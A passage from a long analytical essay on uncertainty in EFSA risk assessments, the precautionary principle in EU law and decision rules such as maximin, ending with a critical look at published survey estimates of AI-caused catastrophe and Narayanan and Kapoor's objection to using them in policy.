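| Option | Harvest | Wildlife | Breeder's total | Ecologist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 90 | 30 | 78 | 54 |
| Conventional | 70 | 50 | 66 | 58 |
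| Organic | 40 | 90 | 50 | 70 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. If the optimistic score for the GM crop's effect on wildlife were 60 instead of 30, the ecologist's total for GM would rise to 72, just above organic farming, so a field trial could change the ecologist's mind. The breeder prefers the GM crop with either score, so for the breeder the trial would be a waste of money. An agency that compares the GM crop only with conventional farming leaves out organic farming, the ecologist's first choice.

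*Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* (2004) answers a scientist who had blamed campaigners and newspapers for public distrust of GM food. Stirling and Mayer cite the mapping study as evidence that members of scientific advisory committees, who usually stress what they have in common, hold "radically divergent views" about which issues to include and how much each matters. They conclude that "those who choose the questions determine the answers".

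Twelve prominent people are too few to show how common each view was in Britain, and they weren't a sample of the public. Wakeford points out that multi-criteria mapping makes experts' assumptions easier to see but isn't a form of citizen participation. The method also produces some divergence itself, since people who choose their own criteria will seldom choose the same ones. It is good at separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about what matters. In *Deliberative mapping* (2007), Burgess, Stirling and colleagues extended it to groups of citizens and specialists working on the same problem. One such project asked four citizens' panels in the London borough of Camden how to deal with the shortage of kidneys for transplant.

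### Good measurements of a disputed question

Between the mapping study and the reply to Burke, Britain ran large field trials of GM crops that survive weedkiller. The first results came out in November 2003. Wildlife did significantly worse in fields of GM oilseed rape and beet than in fields of the conventional crops, but GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize.

Some scientists said that the trials had asked the wrong question. They wanted to compare the GM crop with a conventionally bred crop that also tolerates weedkiller, to show the effect of genetic modification itself. Stirling and Mayer call this a legitimate debate, but not an exclusively scientific one.

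Both questions are well-defined. Farmers choosing what to grow next year, and officials deciding whether to let them, need to know what would happen to wildlife if farmers replaced today's beet with the GM beet. People deciding whether the law should treat GM crops differently from other new crops need to know whether genetic modification itself causes the harm. A panel could reasonably be 90% sure that the switch would harm wildlife and 10% sure that genetic modification is the cause. Reporting either figure as the probability that "GM beet is bad for wildlife" would mislead readers who had the other question in mind.

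Germany's ban on MON810, a GM maize that is poisonous to certain caterpillars, led to a different sort of argument. The government announced the ban in 2009, citing new research that included a laboratory experiment in which the maize's toxin seemed to kill ladybird larvae. Other scientists attacked the quality of this research. Wickson and Wynne (2012), in *Ethics of science for policy in the environmental governance of biotechnology*, use the dispute to argue that values enter this kind of science unacknowledged, both when people design research and when they decide which studies are good enough to count.

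Suppose a panel accepts a laboratory test as evidence that a crop is safe but requires a field study as evidence of harm. Even if the panel calls this scientific rigour, the standard implies that banning a harmless crop is a worse mistake than approving a harmful one, which toxicology cannot settle.

Around the same time, the Commission wanted to let member states ban GM crops for reasons other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses. In *The Anglerfish Deception* (2012), Wickson and Wynne objected that the reform hid underlying problems in EU science and governance. Letting countries add their own values after the risk assessment does nothing about the values already in it.

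In *Reductionism in EFSA Risk Assessments* (2020), Wynne again argues that scientists gain precision by narrowing a question, and that EFSA's ways of narrowing questions are choices that reflect values and could have been different. The outline of *How Has Science come to be Recognised and Institutionalised* (Wynne, 2025) proposes looking at what an innovation promises as well as its risks, which would include asking whether anyone needs a new maize.

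The plant biologist Marcel Kuntz thinks this kind of criticism has gone too far. In *The postmodern assault on science* (2012), he warns that postmodern thinking threatens the foundations of science, and asks who will care what scientists say if all truths are equal. He has a point if someone dismisses the ladybird experiment, or the attacks on it, just because they dislike the implications. But the argument about standards of evidence doesn't depend on all truths being equal. People can agree that the toxin either kills ladybirds or doesn't, and still disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

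### EFSA's reply

Benford and colleagues accept that ambiguity exists, but they think Stirling's four categories fit individual sources of uncertainty better than whole assessments, because one opinion can contain a vague word, an unlisted hazard and a dozen uncertainties that experts can easily quantify. They want panels to define everything they can.

The critics say that numbers are unsuitable for ambiguous questions. Benford and colleagues call a question that a panel can't define "literally unquantifiable", but they think scientific conclusions in words are just as unsuitable for it. Science depends on well-defined concepts, they argue, so it is "doubtful whether scientific assessment of any kind is appropriate" in such cases. A panel that doesn't know what "harm to the countryside" means has no better basis for calling it "low" than for calling it 5%.

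Some of the methods Stirling recommends for ambiguity involve stakeholders or mix values with science. Benford and colleagues reply that these methods are outside EFSA's remit, which covers scientific assessment by independent experts, with the option of public hearings. EFSA should say what it can and cannot quantify, and others can then decide whether to consult more widely.

However, the same document allows EFSA to elicit probabilities from people who would not normally sit on a panel, such as those with practical knowledge of how food is produced. Under that rule, a panel on the Cumbrian caesium could have asked shepherds how probable it was that fenced sheep would stay healthy. But the shepherds would have taken part only as experts on sheep, with no say in what the panel was trying to find out.

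EFSA's remit is a good reason for it not to hold a public debate on GM farming, but it doesn't show that nobody should hold one. It also doesn't settle how many value judgements EFSA's panels make in their assessments.

### Is this sweetener safe?

Suppose the Commission asks EFSA whether a new sweetener is safe. As with the apple juice, the panel has to rewrite the question first. Here are three versions, with invented probabilities:

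- Will a lifetime of drinking one can of sweetened drink a day give fewer than 1 in 100,000 adults cancer? (95% yes)
- Will at least 95% of young children stay below the acceptable daily intake, the equivalent for additives of the tolerable daily intake? (80% yes)
- Will people who switch from sugary drinks to sweetened ones weigh less after two years than if they hadn't switched? (40% yes)

All three questions are well-defined, and the same panel could hold all three probabilities without contradicting itself. If the Commission needs 90% certainty, the sweetener passes on the first question and fails on the other two. If "safe" requires a yes to all three, the subtraction used for the juice gives a probability of at least 15%, and it can't be higher than the 40% for the third question.

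So the panel couldn't have given a number without rewriting the question, but whoever rewrote it decided what matters, and that decision is not a finding about the sweetener. The first version leaves out children. The second covers them, but it is about a limit on intake, and the panel would still have to judge how much harm follows if a child exceeds it. The third compares the sweetener with sugar, which makes sense if people would otherwise have sugary drinks but not if they would have water.

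Some parents may object that sweet drinks teach children to want everything sweet, and that companies shouldn't sell them to children at all. Part of this objection can become a fourth question, whether children who drink these drinks later choose sweeter food. The rest is about what companies should be allowed to do, which no study could settle. EFSA is right not to put a probability on that, but if the Commission hears only about cancer, intake and weight, it may forget that anybody raised the issue.

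### Who should choose the question

Benford and colleagues say that assessors and decision-makers should agree on the main question. If the request doesn't state that question precisely, the panel should give several estimates, for example for different parts of the population, and let officials choose. For the sweetener, the panel could report all three probabilities. That is much better than giving one figure for "safe", and it addresses much of the criticism.

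It also leaves the choice with officials, who have more right to make it than toxicologists because they answer to elected politicians. Stirling and Mayer think deciding what to compare should be an "inclusive process" and not only for experts. The two positions are compatible if the Commission consults people before it sends EFSA the question. Parents could ask for the question about children's intake, manufacturers could ask for the comparison with sugar, and the panel could then work out the probabilities on its own. EFSA's remit would allow this, and neither companies nor campaigners would have a say in the toxicology.

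Stirling and Mayer's strong answer to this is that such choices also come up in the smallest details of the assessment. For the smaller questions within an assessment, Benford and colleagues require agreement only among the assessors. The panel might have to decide whether a slight weight loss in rats counts as harm, or whether to assume that shops will obey a rule on labels. Ten choices like these, with two options each, would make 1,024 versions of the assessment, and no official could consider them all. The panel could instead check which choices would change the conclusion and ask the Commission about those, but the panel would still have to judge which choices to check.

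EFSA's best argument for numbers here is that they reveal disagreements that shared words hide. The two members of the juice panel, for example, could both accept the word "low" despite disagreeing. Benford and colleagues don't want the discussion of such disagreements to end in a compromise. If experts still disagree after it, the report should say so, and panel members can publish a minority opinion.

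There is good evidence that words conceal disagreement. Benford and colleagues cite the American risk analyst Granger Morgan, who reported that when senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the words proposed for its cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between advisers by a factor of about 10,000. Some advisers' figures for "likely" overlapped with others' figures for "unlikely".

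The evidence on the other side comes from case studies, such as those of the Cumbrian farmers, the twelve interviews and the field trials. They show that people can give different answers because they have different questions in mind, but not how often this happens or whether consulting more people leads to better decisions. The cancer guidelines don't show that officials decide better with numbers either.

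These two bodies of evidence are about different disagreements. Asking for figures will reveal that two experts mean different things by "low risk". But if two members of the sweetener panel both say they are 90% sure the sweetener is safe, one thinking of cancer and the other of obesity, the figures match and the disagreement stays hidden. To find the disagreement, they have to write down the question before giving figures.

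## Deciding on precaution with or without a probability

After a panel has answered the agreed question, somebody still has to decide what to do. For example, an official may be considering whether to restrict a food preservative that nobody has proved harmful. The panel has told her how probable it thinks the harm is, or that it can't say. Either way, she needs to know how much evidence the law requires before she can act.

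### What EU law requires

Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the law that created EFSA, defines the precautionary principle for food in the EU. The principle applies when an assessment of the available information has identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" but scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may then adopt provisional measures while they wait for better information. These measures must be proportionate, restrict trade no more than necessary, and be reviewed within a reasonable time. The word "may" allows officials to act but does not require them to, whereas Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle in international law.

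The regulation elsewhere defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of harm, and its preamble describes precaution as a tool for cases where "a risk to life or health exists". Together, these passages would require an official to know something about the probability of harm before using a rule meant for cases where it is unknown. Article 7 itself avoids this problem because it refers to a possibility of harm, which she can identify without any idea how probable the harm is.

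The European Commission had explained how it meant to use the principle two years earlier, in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, stresses that the Commission separated the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. It called the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political decision". Under the Communication, authorities may act when the science is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain and there are signs that the effects could breach the level of protection they have chosen. Leonelli prefers this definition to Article 7 because it clearly covers every kind of scientific uncertainty, including cases where scientists know that a substance can do harm but not how much people take in.

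The leading court case was about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Bacteria that became resistant to it in animals might also resist related drugs used in people. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin from feed, although the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate danger to public health. At the time, nobody had proved that antibiotics in feed led to resistance in people, according to a Court of First Instance press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, arguing that the institutions had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all its claims, according to the UN Environment Programme's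 summary of the case.

The judges did set a lower limit on the evidence required. In passages reproduced in *Precautionary principle*, a note in the *German Law Journal*, they held that a risk assessment need not supply "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real, but that officials may not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. They also described risk assessment as judging the "degree of probability" of harm and its severity. They left the institutions to set the "critical probability threshold" above which society should not have to accept the risk.

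The judges came closer to asking for a probability than the regulation or the Commission did, but they didn't ask for a figure and upheld the ban without one.

### Who decides how much certainty is enough

EFSA divides the work in the same way. Benford and colleagues point out that EU law often requires authorities to "ensure" protection from harm. Since complete certainty is impossible, they leave it to decision-makers to judge how much certainty is enough (EFSA's "practical certainty") or, equivalently, how much uncertainty justifies precautionary action.

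They accept that officials often can't name the level in advance, because it may depend on what a measure costs. In that case the panel can report its answer at several levels. For the apple juice, it could give the increase in kidney stones that it is 70% sure the true figure doesn't exceed, then do the same for 90% and 99%. The official can choose among them once she knows how much a limit on the chemical would cost.

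### A measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 100

Suppose that restricting the preservative would cost €1 million and would avert a loss of €100 million if the preservative is harmful. These are her possible losses:

| | The preservative is harmful | The preservative is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict it** | €1 million | €1 million |
| **Leave it on sale** | €100 million | €0 |

If p is the probability that it is harmful, leaving it on sale costs p × €100 million on average. Restricting it is the better choice when

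p × 100 > 1, which means p > 1 ÷ 100 = 1%.

If the panel judges that p is between 1 and 5%, the average loss from leaving the preservative on sale is between €1 million and €5 million. Restricting it at worst breaks even, so the official can act without knowing where in that range p lies. If the panel says 0 to 5%, the average loss is anywhere from nothing to €5 million, and she can't tell which choice is better. The two ranges differ only at the bottom, by one percentage point, so telling the panel about the 1% threshold before it starts work would save time. The experts could then concentrate on whether they can rule out values below 1%, and wouldn't need to argue about whether the top should be 4% or 6%.

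The lowest band on EFSA's standard scale, 0 to 1%, is labelled "almost impossible". A probability in that band would be low enough to leave this preservative on sale. If the potential loss were €1 billion, however, the threshold would be 0.1%, which falls inside that band, so the decision would remain open despite the label. The worst dangers have the lowest thresholds, and evidence of how well experts judge probabilities is scarcest for rare events.

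The calculation also depends on the size of the loss and how much of it the restriction would prevent. If the restriction would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 2%, and a probability of "1 to 5%" no longer settles the decision because the range falls on both sides of the threshold. If nobody knows whether the loss would be €20 million or €500 million, the threshold could be as high as 5% or as low as 0.2%. An agency that spends a year estimating the probability but relies on somebody's guess for the €100 million loss still has no reliable threshold to compare it with.

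### Deciding without a probability

An official who is given a probability of "0 to 5%", or none at all, can use a rule that doesn't need a single probability. The best known is maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of €1 million if she restricts the preservative and €100 million if she doesn't, so she restricts it.

The standard objection to maximin is that she would still restrict the preservative if the probability of harm were one in a billion, or if the restriction cost €90 million. The economist John Harsanyi remarked that people who took maximin seriously could never cross a street. What the rule recommends also depends on which outcomes are listed. If the preservative keeps out a dangerous bacterium, the worst result of restricting it might be an outbreak that costs €150 million. If that outcome is included, maximin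 favours leaving the preservative on sale.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, argues similarly against strong versions of the precautionary principle. Regulations can be dangerous too, so a principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm would also forbid them. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but makes an exception for some cases of Knightian uncertainty in which the worst outcome is very bad. Even then, he hesitates if avoiding that outcome would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains. He adds that a new technology may have an extraordinary benefit whose probability is just as unknown as that of its worst danger. On Sunstein's account, the €1 million restriction is a good candidate for maximin and the €90 million one isn't.

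In robust satisficing, developed mainly by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the official first decides what result would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of assumptions. Suppose she would accept an average loss of up to €3 million. Leaving the preservative on sale meets that standard only if the probability of harm is 3% or less. Restricting it costs €1 million whatever the probability, which always meets the standard, so she restricts it.

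The answer changes if she would accept a loss of only €0.5 million. Restricting the preservative can never meet that standard, while leaving it on sale meets it as long as the probability of harm is 0.5% or less. The stricter standard leads to a laxer decision, which is odd. Critics also object that the width of a range only matters if the probability might be in the extra part. If she knew that it was below 1%, she would gain nothing from being covered at 50%, so preferring the wider range involves a rough judgement of the probability after all. In the rule's favour, Article 7 already refers to a "level of health protection chosen in the Community", so EU law already includes the idea of choosing a standard in advance.

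She could also apply a cautious rule to the panel's range and decide by its worse end. If that end is 5%, the average loss from leaving the preservative on sale is €5 million, so she restricts it. If the range is 0 to 0.5%, she doesn't, because even the top is below her threshold. This is precaution that uses numbers, and it makes her more careful when the experts know less and so give a wider range. But a panel could trigger restrictions by giving wide ranges to protect itself from blame, and a range of 0 to 100% would take her back to maximin.

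### What Stirling would look at instead

Stirling thinks that when knowledge is poor, officials should pay less attention to how probable a harm is and more to what they could do about it. He recommends monitoring products after approval and preferring reversible choices. He would also have officials treat certain properties as warning signs before anyone has found a specific harm. Examples are a substance's tendencies to persist and to spread, both of which CFCs had.

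In the preservative example, this can help more than a better estimate would. Suppose the official leaves it on sale but pays €0.1 million to watch for illness. If the preservative is harmful, doctors notice after a tenth of the damage, which is €10 million, and she then restricts it for €1 million. Her average loss in millions is

0.1 + p × (10 + 1),

which is less than the €1 million cost of restricting the preservative now, as long as p is below about 8%. So "0 to 5%" is enough for her to choose monitoring over an immediate restriction, although it wasn't enough to choose between restricting the preservative and doing nothing.

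Monitoring only works if the harm shows up early and stops when sales stop. If doctors noticed the harm only after nine-tenths of the damage was done, monitoring would be the better choice only if the probability of harm were below about 1%. With BSE, people fell ill years after eating the beef, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after factories stop making them.

Stirling also favours diversity, which means not relying on a single technology. Suppose three preservatives each have a 3% chance of causing a €100 million loss if every manufacturer uses that one. If each has a third of the market instead, the average loss is still €3 million, but each can cause a loss of only about €33 million. The chance that at least one turns out harmful rises from 3% to almost 9%, assuming that they fail independently. This doesn't help an official who only cares about the average loss, but it does help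 if a €100 million loss would be more than three times as bad as a €33 million one, or if having other preservatives in production makes it easier to abandon a harmful one. Diversity also offers some protection against dangers that nobody has listed.

Finally, Stirling wants people to argue openly about who should have to prove what. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's policy, consumers in the EU usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities acting under the precautionary principle can also require a producer to prove that its product isn't dangerous, but only case by case, not for all products.

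The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a panel puts the probability that a product is harmful at 2 to 40%. If opponents must show that harm is more probable than not, the product stays on sale, because even 40% is below half. If the producer must show that the probability is at most 5%, the product comes off the market, because the panel can't rule out 40%. No producer can prove the complete absence of danger, so officials who shift the burden to producers still have to decide how much proof is enough, as they do here by choosing 5%.

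### Whether numbers weaken precaution

The preservative example suggests that numbers can strengthen the case for acting early. An official who hears that harm is unproven or unlikely may feel she has no grounds for a restriction, but even an unlikely harm can justify protection if the harm is serious and the protection is inexpensive. If she hears that the probability is 1 to 5% and compares it with the costs, she has a reason she can defend in court or to a manufacturer.

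A low probability of harm can justify precaution even when EFSA's conclusion is reassuring. EFSA's contaminants panel was 95 to 99% certain that, tumours aside, current exposure to BEH-TEBP did not raise a health concern, which left a probability of 1 to 5% that it did. If a measure against BEH-TEBP cost 1 and averted a loss of 100, that probability would be enough to justify it. Nobody has published such figures for BEH-TEBP, and a real measure might cost far more than it would save.

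The same example supports Stirling's worry. Few people who read "95–99% certainty" of no concern will ask what a 1 to 5% chance of harm would justify. Most will conclude the matter is closed and stop looking for the dangers that the percentage leaves out. The company selling the product can quote the figure for years after the evidence behind it is out of date. People who can't calculate with probabilities may also find it harder to join the discussion once it is about whether the figure should be 2% or 4%.

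However, debates also close too early without numbers, as the one about BSE did after the Southwood committee wrote "most unlikely". A review date and a list of findings that would change the answer might have kept that question open. Article 7 requires a review, but only of measures that authorities have already taken. Officials who decide not to act have no such duty under Article 7, and a reassuring percentage can do the most damage after that decision.

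### Does precaution need a threshold of its own?

Defenders of probability sometimes argue that precaution depends on it too. Almost any product could hurt somebody, so officials who act on possible harms must ignore some of them. If they ignore the less probable ones, they are using a probability threshold, even if they don't say so. A duty to act on any probability above zero would make them restrict almost everything.

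An official who restricts one preservative and not another, when the stakes and the costs are the same, must think that something else differs, but that may be the evidence rather than the probability of harm. The test the judges set in Pfizer's case excludes conjecture, however probable an official thinks it is, but allows precaution against a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm that is supported by good data. Officials can therefore dismiss many possibilities by asking whether any scientific finding supports them, without judging how probable each one is.

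A fixed threshold would also be a mistake. If officials acted whenever the probability of harm was above 1% and never when it was below, they would spend €90 million to avert a 2% chance of losing €100 million, an average loss of €2 million. They would also refuse to spend €1,000 to avert a 0.5% chance of the same loss, which would save €500,000 on average. The sensible threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert, so it changes from case to case.

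Once a danger has passed the test of evidence, though, the charge is harder to answer. To judge a restriction proportionate, as Article 7 requires, an official has to compare its cost with the harm it might prevent. She can't do that without some idea of how probable the harm is, even if she thinks only that the probability is well above or well below some level. Maximin avoids the need for a probability by treating every possible harm on the list as worth avoiding, but few people would call the results proportionate when the restriction costs €90 million.

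Leonelli finds thresholds in the case law as well. When someone complains that an EU measure is too lax, as Sweden did about the weedkiller paraquat, the judges follow what she calls a "quantitative threshold" approach. She thinks this is legally sound, because it leaves officials their discretion. But she argues that it can't do justice to precaution, because people really dispute whether an uncertain risk is worth running at all. Someone who sees no need for a new weedkiller may reject it at a risk they would accept from a medicine. The calculation allows for this if it counts everything that people would lose without the product. They would lose little without a weedkiller that nobody needs, so even a low probability of harm would justify banning it.

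### Whether officials and the public can use the numbers

All this assumes that people understand the probabilities they receive. While EFSA was still testing its guidance, Lofstedt and Bouder (2017), in *Evidence based uncertainty analysis*, warned that the public would generally struggle with probabilities. They cite studies from the 1990s by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which many people said they would rather just hear whether a substance was safe. Some took a range of estimates as a sign that the agency was incompetent or dishonest. In one study, 65% said they would assume the worst when scientists disagreed about certain environmental health issues.

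But Lofstedt and Bouder also report that people welcome uncertainty in weather forecasts, where they expect it. They say trust in the British agriculture ministry would probably have fallen less if policymakers had been open about the uncertain link between BSE and human disease.

Lofstedt and Bouder also worried that published uncertainties would let campaigners prolong a debate, which is almost the reverse of Stirling's fear that numbers will end one. Opponents of climate regulation have used uncertainty to argue for delay. Sweden and some interest groups have used it to argue for a ban on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Lofstedt and Bouder expected campaigners to treat EFSA's lists of uncertainties as proof that officials should invoke the precautionary principle more often. The drug company Merck paid for part of their research, as did Dutch and Swedish public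 bodies. Merck's funding is no reason to dismiss the argument, but companies have an interest in fewer precautionary bans.

EFSA had already answered this during the public consultation. Its Scientific Committee said that precaution was a matter for decision-makers, and that better information about uncertainty would reduce the problem. This could be true, but the Committee gave no evidence for its prediction about how people will behave. Johnson and Slovic's results don't refute it, because the two questioned members of the public. An official with scientific staff and a threshold in mind is better able to use "1 to 5%" than someone who reads it in a newspaper.

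Lofstedt and Bouder wanted EFSA to test its messages on the people who would receive them, and welcomed its decision to fund independent research on this. But they worried that after more than ten years of work on uncertainty, the agency might find it hard to change its approach if the results were bad.

In March 2019, researchers and practitioners met at the Royal Society in London to discuss EFSA's uncertainty guidance and its companion on communication. Osman, Ayton and colleagues (2019) report in *Evidence based uncertainty* that the group praised EFSA's work as an important first step. The group also wanted EFSA to test the claims in both documents, produce a shorter and more usable version, and find out whether stakeholders and consumers understand how it expresses uncertainty. Osman and colleagues suggest that EFSA have closer contact with the Commission's directorate for health and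 food safety, whose staff use many of its opinions. Lofstedt and Bouder are two of the five authors, so their paper is not an independent second opinion.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether wording affects officials' decisions. They could give officials the same opinion in three versions, one "95–99% certain" that there is no health concern, another giving a "1–5% probability" that there is one, and a third calling a health concern "extremely unlikely". They would then ask each official whether to adopt a measure that costs €1 million and would avert a loss of €100 million. The three versions mean the same thing on EFSA's scale, so if the answers differed by version, the wording would be influencing the decisions.

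## Putting a probability of AI catastrophe through the same checks

The official in the preservative example got her "1 to 5%" from a panel of toxicologists. Officials who make decisions about AI also hear percentages, some much higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a similar figure not unreasonable. But in the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

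### Surveys, a tournament and a panel

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

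AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25% in what appears to be the same survey.

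Only one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and about half of those who did gave a probability of at least 10%. Without an assumption about those who didn't reply, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and blames misunderstandings for its poor reputation with some readers. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts used to find people.

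The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, spent months trying to change one another's minds and could earn money by doing so. Few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

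The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or two. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

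| Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | 1–25% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25–12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | about 0–1% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people dying within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Not in the Institute's summary |
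| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% | Not in the Institute's summary |

The answer also depends on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk who were about to attend a summit on the subject gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

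Adding more answers doesn't help much if they all have the same origin, just as repeating a laboratory test doesn't help much if the batch was mislabelled. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The researchers warn that these answers probably echo the models' training data, which includes the published surveys. Human experts have read those surveys too, so even a thousand answers from models and experts may contain little more evidence than one.

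### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think officials should ignore all these figures. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to governments acting on them. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, you would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing their models openly, owes the same explanation to those who lose by it.

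Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as a car insurer does with earlier accidents. Forecasters have tried comparing AI catastrophe to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that you can't learn from any of these whether people will build an AI far more capable than themselves or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a perfect reference class, so AI catastrophe differs from other events in degree.

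Another way to support a probability is to calculate it from an accepted theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can work out how rare the large ones are. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor consider far shakier than the physics of asteroids. The estimate also doesn't show whether people would stay in control.

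The remaining way is to rely on a forecaster's record, and they have a mathematical argument against this. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that he never goes below 1%, so he overestimates every rarer event. Suppose the two answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take about 100 million answers before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other ninety-nine outweighs the difference.

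That number assumes the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects them equally on the ninety-nine in every hundred where they agree, so it cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, of which only 1,000 or so would be about events rare enough to tell the two apart. So scoring can detect people who overestimate rare events, given enough questions about them. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions about disasters that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the third part of the argument relies on the first.

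Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

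*P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. That criticism applies to people who say that unique events have no probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't say this. They would agree with EFSA that a subjective probability means something, but they require much more than EFSA's "at least some relevant evidence" before a government uses one.

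A reader's comment below the essay is harder to answer. The reader asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but the reader wants policies that would also be worthwhile if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof and should have to justify their figures. Someone who thinks companies should have to show their products are safe could just as reasonably ask the companies to justify low figures.

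### What the percentages are probabilities of

EFSA's first check is whether a study or observation could settle the question, at least in principle. "Extinction by 2100" passes, even though no one would be left to observe it, but "permanent and severe disempowerment" does not. Suppose that in 2090 AI systems run every large company and most ministries, and people live comfortably but could not take back control. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether humanity had been disempowered. They could also never confirm that the situation was permanent, because that would mean waiting forever.

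LEAP's definition is better because one can count deaths. But it also depends on whether AI caused the catastrophe, and some of LEAP's experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. A panel would have to decide beforehand, for example, whether to count a nuclear war in which armies used AI to choose targets.

The definitions also cover different events. If an AI system started a war that killed 15% of humanity, the war would count for LEAP but not for AI Impacts, unless it led to something worse. The comfortable world of 2090 might count for AI Impacts but not for LEAP.

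In late 2025, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It reports at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years for 18 of those risks. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a bad hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less alarming than it sounds beside a 10% probability by 2100.

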